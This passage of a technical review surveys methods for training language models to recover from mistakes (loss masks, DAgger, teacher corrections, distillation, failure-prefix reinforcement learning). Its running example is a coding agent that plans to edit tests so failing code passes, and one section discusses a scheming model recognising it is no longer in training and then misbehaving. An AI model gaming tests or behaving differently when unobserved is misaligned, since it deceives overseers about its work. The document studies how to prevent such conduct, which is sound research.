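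Reliability flags are also harder to use for recovery than for noisy text. In the experiment, the researchers marked every word as reliable at test time, which was accurate because the test text was clean. When an agent is in use, no one flags its bad plans. If every bad plan in training were flagged, the agent might learn to object only when it sees a flag, and would then carry out its own bad plans when they weren't flagged. A developer would have to remove the flags from at least some examples, or train a separate program to add them during use.

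These experiments show that masked errors can harm a model's general ability to predict text. The commenter's claim was about how a model behaves, and none of the experiments measured how often a model writes the kind of error it read in training.

### Whether models remember masked text

Privacy research has tested more directly whether models learn facts from masked messages. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) inserted made-up secrets into fine-tuning data and tested whether models could recall them. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, was trained to classify banking queries. Some examples contained an invented customer name and a four-digit code, and the reply had to repeat the code. The loss covered only the reply. The masked query showed the code in one version and replaced it with the word "redacted" in the other.

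Afterwards, the researchers hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. If the right code has rank $r$, its exposure is

$$\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r$$

which is about 13.3 for first place and about 1 for a middling rank. When the query had shown the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions. The typical code thus ranked no better than about 4,350th, which is close to chance. When the query had hidden the code, the typical code ranked first after 16 repetitions. The models that could see the code had learned to copy it. Given a query with a different code, they repeated the new one every time.

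The code was always in the target too, so the experiment does not test facts found only in masked text, but it is relevant to confessions. A model that can see the lie can use it to write the confession, and has little need to store the fact that it lies. If a developer deletes the lie and keeps the confession, the model has to memorize the admission, like the model that was given the redacted code. This is a reason to leave masked misconduct visible to the model. The protection may be weaker for anything the confession adds, such as a motive that the earlier text doesn't show.

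Two other studies concern text that appears only in the input. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that uses a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model, to extract the queries someone later uses to fine-tune it. The attack failed when the fine-tuning masked the loss on those queries. This is evidence against what the commenter reported, although a model could learn a fact from a query without being able to recite the query.

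Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues found some support for it in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned models on documents, including hospital records, whose personal details appeared in the inputs but not in the target answers. After this training, a small Llama model was more confident about patients' and doctors' names in the hospital records.

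When given the 50 tokens before a name plus the name's first letter, the original model completed 25 names correctly, and five fine-tuned versions completed between 29 and 91. But the number of different names did not grow, with 15 before fine-tuning and 12 to 15 after. Szep and colleagues also do not report whether the loss excluded the inputs, and if it included them, the names were ordinary training targets.

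The experiments by Wang and colleagues are closer to a test of behavior. When they masked authors' names, the model still learned how to continue after a name, though it rarely wrote one itself. In recovery training, the equivalent would be a model that learns to object after a bad plan without learning to make such plans itself.

They also varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. As the amount grew, the masked model's own writing became more toxic, but much less so than the writing of a model trained without a mask. The commenter would predict this remaining rise, but it could also have other causes, such as toxic sentences that the automatic classifier missed and so left in the loss.

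*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports on models that read a special marker token throughout part of their training. Some learned to predict the marker, while for others it was masked from the loss. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, the models with the masked marker were markedly safer, for reasons the paper describes as poorly understood. The mask covered only the marker, so the result is not evidence about the effect of masking bad reasoning itself.

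### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published experiment appears to have compared a stop-gradient with a loss mask on recovery data, or measured how often a model starts a misaligned plan before and after masked recovery training. Ye and colleagues came closest by counting retracted steps with and without a mask, but they studied random mathematical errors in models trained from scratch.

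A suitable test would start with a coding agent that plans to edit tests in, say, 5% of tasks. The researchers would collect examples in which it makes such a plan, objects and repairs the code, and then train four copies of the agent:

1. one on good runs only;
2. one on good runs and recoveries, with the ordinary loss;
3. one on the same data, with a mask over the bad plans;
4. one on the same data, with a stop-gradient over the bad plans.

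The first copy would get extra good runs, so that all four copies had about the same amount of text to predict outside the bad plans. Without the first copy, the researchers could not tell whether a change in the onset rate came from the recoveries or from more fine-tuning.

The researchers would measure onset by having each agent start new tasks with no inserted reasoning. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% with the usual statistical standards takes about 8,000 tasks per agent, and detecting one from 0.5% to 0.6% takes about 86,000. For rare plans, it would take less computation to calculate the probability that each trained agent assigns to a fixed set of bad plans written by the original agent. Schwarzschild and colleagues use exposure for the same purpose, to detect changes too small to show up in what a model writes. The researchers would measure the correction rate separately, by starting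 every agent from the same bad plans.

If onset rose under the mask but not under the stop-gradient, the commenter would be right about the cause. If it rose equally under both, the likely cause would be the recovery text and the parameters it shares with the plan, and blocking gradients would not help. A lower correction rate under the stop-gradient would mean that the gradient it blocks helps agents notice bad plans. Repeating the test with confessions instead of repairs would show whether the anti-scheming researchers lost anything by leaving confessions out.

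## Correcting a model on its own mistakes

A loss mask controls which tokens a model learns to write, but developers must also decide whose mistakes to include in the training examples. Correction data is on-policy if the model being trained wrote the bad prefix, and off-policy if the prefix came from a program, a person or another model. The correction can come from any source, including a stronger model or another attempt by the same model.

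### Why another model's mistakes may not help

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning, masked them, and trained several models to recognise and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple synthetic tasks. Often a model caught its own error and then repeated it. The artificial errors covered the models' real ones well, so poor coverage does not explain the failure.

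A more likely explanation is that the model would not have made most of the inserted errors itself. After retracting one, it can write the step it would have written anyway, which is usually right. But if the model made the error itself, doing this repeats the error. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right and a program inserts errors at random. The model's first choice after retracting an inserted error is right about 90% of the time. On steps it got wrong unaided, its first choice is right much less often, because it finds those steps hard. Training on inserted errors can therefore teach a model to retract a step and carry on as normal, which doesn't work when the mistake is its own.

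A second experiment also measured attempted corrections separately from successful ones. For *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses that began off-topic, admitted the error and then answered the question. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures containing 10% to 90% of these examples, with the off-topic openings masked. They then disrupted the model's responses by altering its internal states as it wrote, a technique called activation steering. Models trained on more correction data restarted their answers more often, but the share of new attempts that improved on the first stayed about the same. The training may have taught the model the form of a correction without the ability to improve its answer, or the model may have reached a limit that such data cannot raise.

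A fixed set of a model's own mistakes can gradually become off-policy, because fine-tuning changes the model's first answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes fine-tuning a model on its own wrong answers, each paired with a correct one. The model learned to give better first answers and to change little or nothing on its second attempt. Its corrections also transferred poorly to first answers unlike those in the training data.

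Tsui's fine-tuning experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Training Llama 3.1 8B on text from a reasoning model greatly reduced its blind spot, and the improvement carried over to mathematics problems even though over 98% of the text was not about mathematics. However, Tsui's main test gave every model the same ready-made errors. The experiment therefore shows that a habit of correcting can spread from one subject to another, but not that the habit works on errors the model is prone to make.

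### Reflective Recovery

*Reflective Recovery* builds on-policy correction data without any teacher. The researchers

1. had the model write eight solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems;
2. used a program to check the final answers, and set aside the failures;
3. cut each failed solution partway through, at the halfway point in the main experiment;
4. had the same model write five new continuations from the cut;
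5. kept the continuations that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them with the prefix masked.

They applied this to two models trained on R1's output, using 6,000 recoveries for each. For comparison, they trained the same models by rejection fine-tuning (RFT) on 6,000 solutions that reached the right answer without a restart.

| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | RFT | Reflective Recovery |
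|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 7B | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 14B | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 7B | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| Minerva | 14B | 43.8% | 47.4% | 50.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7B | 34.4% | 35.0% | 36.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 14B | 48.3% | 53.1% | 55.3% |

Training on recoveries beat training on ordinary correct solutions in every row, including on programming, which was not in the training data, but the margins are modest. On AIME 2025, RFT alone accounts for 4.7 of the smaller model's 7.5-point gain. The remaining 2.8 points equal less than one of the exam's 30 problems, although the researchers averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

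They also argue that adding more recoveries keeps helping, whereas adding more RFT data does not. The 7B model's AIME 2025 score fell from 35.3% to 30.0% when the RFT data grew from 8,000 to 10,000 solutions, while 10,000 recoveries gave 43.3%. But those recoveries included a second round, built from continuations that had failed in the first. With first-round recoveries alone, the score also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%. The decline may have come from drawing more examples from the same 3,000 problems, and the second round may have helped by adding harder examples.

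A prefix cut from a failed solution may not contain an error. If the model went wrong in the second half, the first half is sound, and training on a successful continuation from it teaches the model nothing about recovery. Keeping only the successful continuations makes sound prefixes even more common in the training data. Suppose half of the failed solutions go wrong before the cut, and the model reaches the right answer in 50% of continuations from a sound prefix but only 10% from a faulty one. Only one in six of the examples kept would then contain an error.

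Cutting later would capture more errors, but a cut at three-quarters of the length lowered the score on five of seven benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 60 and 29 for the RFT model, but such phrases are weak evidence, as the failures that Yang and colleagues read showed. A better control would be a model trained on masked continuations of successful solutions, cut at the same point. If it improved as much, the benefit would not depend on the errors.

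Mixing ordinary solutions with recoveries worked slightly better than using recoveries alone. With 4,000 ordinary solutions and 6,000 recoveries, the 7B model scored 62.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 60.0% for 10,000 recoveries. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model needs examples of starting well as well as of recovering.

The method relies on a program to identify failures. If a coding agent edits a test and the test passes, the program counts the run as a success. The run then yields no recovery data, and RFT would train on it in full.

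### DAgger

Without a teacher, a model can only learn recoveries that it already produces by chance. DAgger, or Dataset Aggregation, gets them from an expert instead. Ross and colleagues tested it on steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the software records every situation it reaches.
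3. The expert states what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. The software adds these situations and answers to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. A new version of the learner trains on the combined data, and the process returns to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert may take some of the actions, because a poor learner would otherwise reach many situations that a better one never reaches. At the end, the developer keeps the version that performs best in validation.

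The learner's bad actions lead to new situations but never become labels. In the running example, if the agent plans to edit the test, the expert gives one answer for the moment before the plan, such as inspecting the function, and another for the moment after it, such as objecting that the edit would hide the bug. Training on the first answer lowers the onset rate, and training on the second raises the correction rate. Masked recovery examples supply only the second answer.

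The guarantee comes from comparing runs in which the learner takes the first few steps and the expert takes the rest. Moving the handover one step later lets the learner choose one more action. If it chooses as the expert would, the cost stays the same. Otherwise the cost rises by at most $u$. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes $T$ such changes, so a learner with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$. This was 0.5 in the earlier example with $u = 5$. If one mistake can ruin the whole 100-step run, $u$ is 100 and the bound is 10, no better than the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning.

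Ross and colleagues then show that DAgger finds a learner of this kind. After a number of rounds of order $uT$, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one version satisfies

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner could achieve over all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with the task.

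The expert does not have to be perfect, because the bound compares the learner with the expert and not with an ideal. But the expert must be able to answer in any situation the learner reaches, including ones the expert would never have got into. It must also be good at recovering from those situations, or $u$ will be large.

The learner must also be able to imitate the expert in this wider range of situations, so $\varepsilon_N$ may be higher than the error rate on the expert's own recordings. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks do not have. With $u = 5$ and $T = 100$, "order $uT$" means roughly 500 rounds, far more than a developer would normally run with a language model.

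### Handing the task to a teacher

When DAgger is applied to language models, the expert is usually a larger model, called the teacher, and the learner is a smaller one, called the student. Each step is normally a whole turn, with some reasoning and a tool call. A language agent's context includes all its earlier output, so the student's bad turns stay in the context for both models. Training only on the teacher's answers therefore has the same effect as masking the student's turns.

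When the teacher gives one answer per turn, there is no direct way to check whether each answer was good, because only a finished run can pass or fail a test. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead had a student work on a software bug until a randomly chosen turn, up to the thirtieth, and then had the teacher finish the task. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the teacher found and repaired it. The researchers kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests, and masked the student's turns.

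The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher. The table gives the student's results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Further training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full teacher runs | 40.0% |
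| Corrections, without the mask | 31.8% |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Replacing some of the full runs with corrections added up to 4 points. Removing the mask eliminated almost all the benefit of training, even though every run ended in working code. This effect is much larger than the roughly 1-point gain Slinko and colleagues got from masking. They masked only steps that an unreliable critic flagged as harmful, whereas Lauffer and colleagues masked everything the student wrote.

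The mask made no difference for the smaller student, a 7-billion-parameter model that resolved 17% of issues on a different test set with or without it, up from 13.3% before training. Training each student on its own complete successful runs had little effect on the smaller model but severely damaged the larger one. The reason is unclear, but developers cannot assume that a larger model will do well without a mask just because a small one did.

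A handover weakens DAgger's guarantee because the teacher's actions then determine which situations come next, and these may be ones the student would never reach alone. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acted, chosen at random, and the teacher's share of turns fell as training went on. The teacher gave an answer at every turn, even when the student acted, and the loss used only the teacher's answers.

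They compared this method with several others, using students from the Qwen3 family and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified issues that each student resolved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Full teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
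| Student and teacher alternate at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The last two rows suggest that the teacher's advice helps when it is given throughout a run that the student keeps influencing. Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's token probabilities differed from the teacher's on text the student had written. With full teacher runs, the gap shrank at first and then grew again as training continued, while with either form of mixed run it stayed small. One would expect this pattern from exposure bias.

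### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation leaves all the writing to the student. The teacher reads the result and gives its own probability for each token, and training then weights the token by

$$w_t = \log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training makes a token more probable if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less probable if the teacher gives it a lower one. Suppose the student gives a probability of 5% to the word that commits it to editing the test, and the teacher gives that word 0.1%. The weight is then about −3.9, so training directly discourages the plan, whereas a mask would only avoid reinforcing it.

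However, this method can adjust only what the student writes. If the student objects to its bad plans once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of containing an objection. Training can therefore make bad plans rarer without showing the student what to do after writing one.

*PivotOPD* (He, Chang et al., 2026) found this weakness in the household tasks of ALFWorld. At each turn, a program with full knowledge of the simulated house calculated the fewest actions still needed to finish the task. The researchers called an action a pivotal mistake if it increased that number or made the task impossible. They trained Qwen3-8B by on-policy distillation, and the teacher was a copy of the same model with access to extra information.

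The student's overall failure rate fell from 79% to 56%, but failures that followed a pivotal mistake only fell from 51% of tasks to 49%. Training had almost eliminated the original wrong actions, whose median probability dropped from 0.999 to below 0.00001. But the best action still had a probability below 1% at every turn where the student had made those mistakes, so it hadn't learned what to do instead. It failed again on about seven in ten of the tasks it had previously failed after a pivotal mistake.

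On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which the companies behind closed models often do not release. DAgger needs only the teacher's text.

### How much help a teacher has to give

Teachers are expensive, and a fair comparison has to count the runs that researchers pay for and then discard. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) makes such a comparison for three kinds of task. The researchers first trained a student on full teacher runs. They then let the student attempt tasks, had the teacher take over at a random turn, and varied how long the teacher continued. They computed the loss only on the teacher's turns.

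On TB-Dev, a set of 70 command-line tasks, a student trained with three teacher turns per run scored 5.4 points higher than the best student trained only on full teacher runs (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.4), and its teaching cost 83% less. On HotpotQA, which requires searching Wikipedia, two teacher turns gained 0.5 points at 20% lower cost. On ALFWorld, the student clearly improved on its starting point only when the teacher finished the task, and even then it did not clearly beat the best student trained on full runs.

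Using three teacher turns instead of the original DAgger's single turn raised the TB-Dev score by 7.8 points and cost only 11% more. The first turn after a handover is the most expensive because the teacher has to process the student's whole history. Later turns can reuse most of that processing at about a tenth of the usual price per token. A single turn may also be too short to show a recovery. In the running example, it might contain the objection to editing the test but not the repair.

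On TB-Dev, letting the teacher finish changed the score by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. The last turns of a long continuation may even be harmful. In one HotpotQA experiment, discarding everything after the third teacher turn removed only 1.6% of the training text and raised accuracy by 0.34 points. The researchers suspect that a long continuation often means the teacher was struggling, which makes its late turns poor examples.

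Another way to save money is to call the teacher only when the student has failed. This reduced teaching costs by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on HotpotQA and did not clearly change on ALFWorld. Discarding the teacher's failures does not reduce teaching costs, and it did not clearly improve accuracy on either benchmark.

Short continuations also compared well with on-policy distillation. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, they raised success in unfamiliar houses from 71.5% to 77.2% in 0.67 hours on one Nvidia H100. Distillation reached at most 72.9%, even after 9.9 hours. Li and colleagues found a smaller gap, so the size of the advantage depends on the task and the models. Neither study tested whether distillation would catch up if the student first learned some recoveries from the teacher's text.

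### Replacing the mistake or recovering from it

A teacher can also remove the student's mistake. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 72-billion-parameter teacher read each failed run by a 7-billion-parameter student, found the earliest error and replaced only that step. The student then continued from there. If it failed again, the teacher corrected the next error, up to five corrections in total. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction, which used about 800 tokens in mathematics and 1,300 in search tasks.

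After fine-tuning on the corrected runs, the student averaged 46.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.0% after imitating full teacher runs on the same number of tasks. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 52.3%, slightly above the teacher's 51.1%.

These corrected runs contain no recoveries, because the teacher's step replaces the student's error. In the running example, the plan to edit the test would disappear, and the agent would practise inspecting the function instead. This trains the student to avoid errors where it is weak, but gives it no examples of what to do when it fails to avoid them. Lyu and colleagues derive a bound that grows in proportion to task length, but only if the student's error rate is low in the situations it reaches itself. They say it does not guarantee a solution to drift in practice.

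He and colleagues found a pivotal mistake in 59% of 262 failed ALFWorld runs by three models. The first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, leaving plenty of time to repair it. To measure how much recovery could add, they replayed 72 of these runs by Qwen3-8B from the mistake onward, changing a few actions and letting the model choose the rest.

| Change to the run | Runs that then succeeded |
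|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Right action in place of the mistake | 59% |
| Mistake kept, right action at each of the next two turns | 58% |
| Right action at one randomly chosen later turn | 17% |

Taking two good actions after the mistake therefore worked about as well as never making it. In DAgger's terms, the cost $u$ of a single mistake is small here for an expert that knows the right action. It may not be small where an action cannot be undone.

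Their own method trains both abilities. A teacher model reads each finished run, knowing whether the run succeeded, and picks out turns where the student may have gone wrong. It names the action the student should have taken and an action for each of the next few turns. A copy of the student receives each recovery action as a hint and writes a response that leads to it. The student then trains on that response without seeing the hint. The correction is therefore in the student's own style, and the student practices recoveries it would almost never have produced alone.

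After this training, Qwen3-8B recovered from the 72 mistakes about nine times as often as before and more than three times as often as it did after on-policy distillation. Its recovery rate was 26.9 percentage points higher than that of a version trained only to avoid mistakes.

Overall success did not always improve as much. A smaller student completed 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks with the full method, 72.5% with avoidance training alone, and 64.7% with recovery training alone. A student that rarely makes pivotal mistakes has few chances to benefit from correcting them more often. On WebShop's shopping tasks, adding recovery training raised the same student's best validation score by 21.5 points. The full method also raised an Nvidia Nemotron model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 from on-policy distillation.

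### When the teacher is wrong

The teachers in these studies often had to guess where a student had gone wrong. On ALFWorld, where He and colleagues could check these guesses against the program's calculation, the teacher picked at least one turn within one turn of the first pivotal mistake in 77.8% of failed runs. Accuracy matters, because giving the same kind of hints at random turns reduced the smaller student's success from 73.7% to 62.6%.

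Lyu and colleagues guard against bad advice by keeping a correction only if the student then solves the task. A weak teacher therefore mainly reduces the amount of data rather than its quality. This works when a correct result is a reliable sign of good conduct, as it usually is in mathematics. But the method would also keep a correction that advised the student to edit the test, because the student would then pass.

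A teacher may also adopt the student's bad plan. Lauffer and colleagues rewrote the student's history in the teacher's format and did not tell the teacher that another model had produced it. The student's mistakes were therefore presented to the teacher as its own, which is the condition under which Tsui found the blind spot. After a handover, the teacher could continue the bad plan, and the student would be trained on that continuation because the teacher's part is not masked.

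The repetitive runs in Lauffer and colleagues' experiment may be a mild case of this. Some runs passed all the tests despite long loops, such as reading files 20 or more times in a row. These runs made up only 3.6% of the larger student's corrections, but leaving them in the training data lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%, even though the mask covered the student's turns. Either the teacher sometimes continued the loop, or the repetition did harm as context despite being masked.

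As a precaution, researchers can show the teacher the student's work as someone else's and ask what is wrong with it before asking the teacher to continue it. He et al. and Lyu et al. both had the teacher review the student's work this way. Researchers could test whether this helps by giving a teacher the same bad plans, presented either as its own work or as someone else's to review, and counting how often it carries them out in each case.

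### Models that are stronger than their teachers

Humans could also act as the expert, and AI safety researchers have discussed whether this would work for a scheming model. Suppose a developer trains the model to imitate human answers on 1% of tasks, then uses it on the rest without supervision. The model has a reason to imitate well as long as it might be in training. But halfway through a long answer, it may notice that it has made small mistakes a human would not have made. Humans wrote the opening of every training answer, so the model can conclude that it is no longer in training and start to misbehave. One-word answers avoid the problem because they have no opening in which the model could notice mistakes.

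The proposed solution was to have the model begin some training answers and a human continue them, so that a model-written opening would no longer be a sign that training was over. A reader replied that this was essentially DAgger, and that the danger was the familiar drift away from training data, which DAgger bounds. One of the proposers agreed that their method was a slight variation on DAgger, and that the bounds apply under assumptions that seem reasonable but that nobody can prove for neural networks. But the proposer maintained that drift poses a serious risk in this setting only if the model is also scheming.

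The reply is right about drift, but the bound only limits average errors in situations like those in training. A model that could recognise real use by some other sign, such as the date or the kind of task, could still behave differently during real use. A low average error also gives little assurance if one departure from the expert can be catastrophic, since $u$ is then very large. The proposers limited their claim to tasks where no single failure does great harm.

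Imitation appeals to safety researchers partly because a human expert only has to avoid writing harmful answers, not recognise them. Recovery training gives up some of that advantage, because the expert must see that an opening is bad in order to continue it well. If a model's bad plan is too subtle for the expert to detect, the expert may unknowingly continue it, and the model will learn to do the same. The bound doesn't protect against this, because it only guarantees that the model will do nearly as well as the expert.

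Knowing how a run ended can partly make up for a teacher being no more capable than its student. When He and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as its own teacher and showed the teacher the outcome, their method still beat the others they tested under the same condition. Its results were within 5 points of those with a much larger teacher on search questions and shopping, but 10.2 points lower on ALFWorld. The teacher loses this advantage if the outcome it sees is wrong, for example when the agent has edited the test so that a failed run is recorded as a pass.

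## Rewarding recovery from a flawed start

Supervised recovery training needs examples of good corrections, which someone has to find or write. Reinforcement learning needs only a grader, and it makes all successful attempts more probable, including those that succeed by recovering. Li and Goyal suspected that this was how reinforcement learning restored recovery in their weaker students. But grading only the outcome also rewards the mistake that made the recovery necessary.

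### One score for the whole run

Suppose the coding agent attempts the same task eight times. Two runs start with the plan to edit the test (A). In one of them, the agent objects (B) and repairs the code (C). In the other, it edits the test. Of the six runs that start well, five repair the code and one fails. Assume for now that the grader catches edited tests and gives those runs a reward of 0. Six of the eight runs then earn 1, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantage is +0.58 for each successful run and −1.73 for each failed run.

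The update applies an advantage of +0.58 to every token of the recovered run, so it reinforces A as much as B and C. The run that edits the test also contains A, but its advantage is −1.73, so the two advantages on A add up to −1.15. The advantages on the six good openings add up to +1.15. On balance, training makes the bad plan less probable because runs without it succeed more often.

How strong this counterforce is depends on the gap in success rates. Let $p$ be the onset rate $p(A)$, $c$ the success rate of runs that contain A, and $s$ the success rate of runs that don't. The average reward is $pc + (1-p)s$, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of A is

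$$p(1-p)(c-s)$$

This is negative as long as bad openings do worse, but it moves towards zero as the agent gets better at recovering and $c$ approaches $s$. It is also close to zero when $p$ is small, because few runs then contain the plan.

In mathematics, a model's accuracy can depend heavily on how its attempt begins. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from the first 30% of its own earlier attempts. On problems it solved only some of the time, it was right 50.3% of the time when it started from scratch, 38.3% when it continued from a wrong attempt, and 70.3% when it continued from a correct one. Ordinary reinforcement learning should therefore discourage bad openings, even though it occasionally rewards one.

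The counterforce is much less reliable for misaligned plans. Suppose the grader checks only whether the tests pass. The run that edits the test now also earns 1, so seven of the eight runs succeed and the advantages on A sum to +0.76. The update makes the plan more likely, and the agent earns no more for dropping it than for carrying it out. Reinforcement learning can teach recovery from a bad plan only if the grader gives a lower score when the agent carries it out.

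### Starting from the bad step

A developer can avoid rewarding the plan to edit the test by writing it into the agent's response before the run begins. All eight runs then start just after the plan, and the grader scores each continuation against the others. The update covers only the tokens the agent wrote, so the plan gets no direct update. If two of the eight runs object to the plan and repair the code, each gets an advantage of +1.73, and the six that edit the test each get −0.58.

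This design applies a loss mask in reinforcement learning, so it could still have a mask's indirect effects. Unlike masked fine-tuning, it also makes the bad continuations less probable. The model generates the corrections itself, so they are on-policy even if the opening is not. Peng and colleagues used this design to train models to abandon unsafe reasoning.

However, training on these runs no longer discourages A. Every run in the group contains it, so there are no runs without the plan to compare against. A developer who wants to keep the onset rate down needs to train the agent on ordinary runs as well. The opening also has to be the right difficulty. When the agent never objects to a plan, all eight runs get a reward of 0 and the update is zero.

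### Failure-prefix conditioning

Kim and colleagues turned to flawed openings for a different reason. Their model had become too good at its training questions. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 runs contain no failure, and the model learns nothing from those groups. More generally, a question's weight in training is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the model's accuracy on it, so the weight is greatest when the model is right half the time.

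Their method makes easy questions harder by starting the model partway into one of its own rare failures. They

1. had the model answer each of 7,500 competition problems 128 times;
2. picked the 2,147 problems it got right between 121 and 127 times, and kept one wrong attempt at each;
3. cut each wrong attempt at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length;
4. sampled 32 continuations from each cut, and kept the cut where accuracy was closest to 50%;
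5. trained the model by reinforcement learning from those openings.

Accuracy tends to fall as the opening includes more of the wrong attempt, though not always steadily, so there is usually a point to cut the attempt that makes the task suitably difficult. The table shows the results of training. The last three columns cover 131 problems that every model solved on some attempts but not others, with each model continuing from its own attempts.

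| Training | Average on five benchmarks | No opening supplied | After 30% of a wrong attempt | After 30% of a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same questions, no openings | 40.7% | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New questions of medium difficulty | 44.0% | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong openings, cut to give 50% accuracy | 44.5% | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
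| Wrong openings, cut at halfway | 44.3% | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Models trained on wrong openings scored only slightly higher on the benchmarks than a model trained on the same number of new questions of medium difficulty. With a longer response limit, the model trained on new questions reached 44.4%. Most of the benchmark gain could therefore come from practice at the right difficulty, whatever makes the questions difficult. However, only the models trained on wrong openings recovered well when they had to continue from part of a wrong attempt. The model trained on new questions did slightly worse than the original model on this test.

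They also gained less from a correct opening, which suggests that they had become more likely to abandon a line of reasoning whether or not it was sound. As a result, the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong openings shrank from 32 points to 18.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning discourages bad openings because of that gap, so this kind of training may weaken the pressure against errors in any later training. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the model went wrong at the start.

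Where the attempts were cut did not matter much. Choosing cuts to aim for 25% or 75% accuracy gave averages of 44.2% and 43.9%. Cutting every attempt halfway worked nearly as well as searching for the best cut, and the search had used 1.94 billion tokens. Adding the questions the model still often failed, without giving it openings for them, lowered the average to 42.3%. Kim and colleagues suspect that many of those questions soon became too easy to teach the model anything, but the drop suggests that mixing in ordinary runs can hurt performance.

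The openings also became less useful as the model trained. Training longer on the same ones never raised the average above 44.5%, but collecting new failures from the trained model and repeating the process brought it to 45.0%.

### Borrowed and injected errors

A weaker model can supply wrong attempts with much less compute. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of wrong answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to train Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The loss on those openings was set to zero. One opening, for a question about school enrolment, contained the false claim that 103 lies between 150 and 200. The Qwen3 model continued with "Let's re-evaluate the problem step by step" and reached the right total.

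Instead of choosing each cut in advance, they adjusted it during training. If $\rho$ is the share of the wrong answer that the model has to start from, and $a$ is the share of its 16 runs that recovered, then after each round

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + 0.2\,(a - 0.75)$$

with $\rho$ kept between 0 and 0.5. When all 16 runs recover, the next opening is longer by 5% of the wrong answer. When only eight do, it is shorter by the same amount. Each problem has its own $\rho$, so the openings grow as the model improves. This gave an average gain of 15.6 points over the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 13.5 points for openings of a fixed length.

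Xu and colleagues also varied the source of the openings for that model.

| Opening | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 39.6% |
| Weaker model's correct answers | 36.6% |
| Random tokens | 40.5% |
| The model's own wrong answers from before training | 40.7% |
| Weaker model's wrong answers | 42.2% |

Correct openings from the same weak model were harmful, so the benefit did not come just from starting partway through an answer. But random tokens, which contain no mistaken reasoning to correct, gave about a third of the gain, so part of the benefit may come from general practice at ignoring distracting text.

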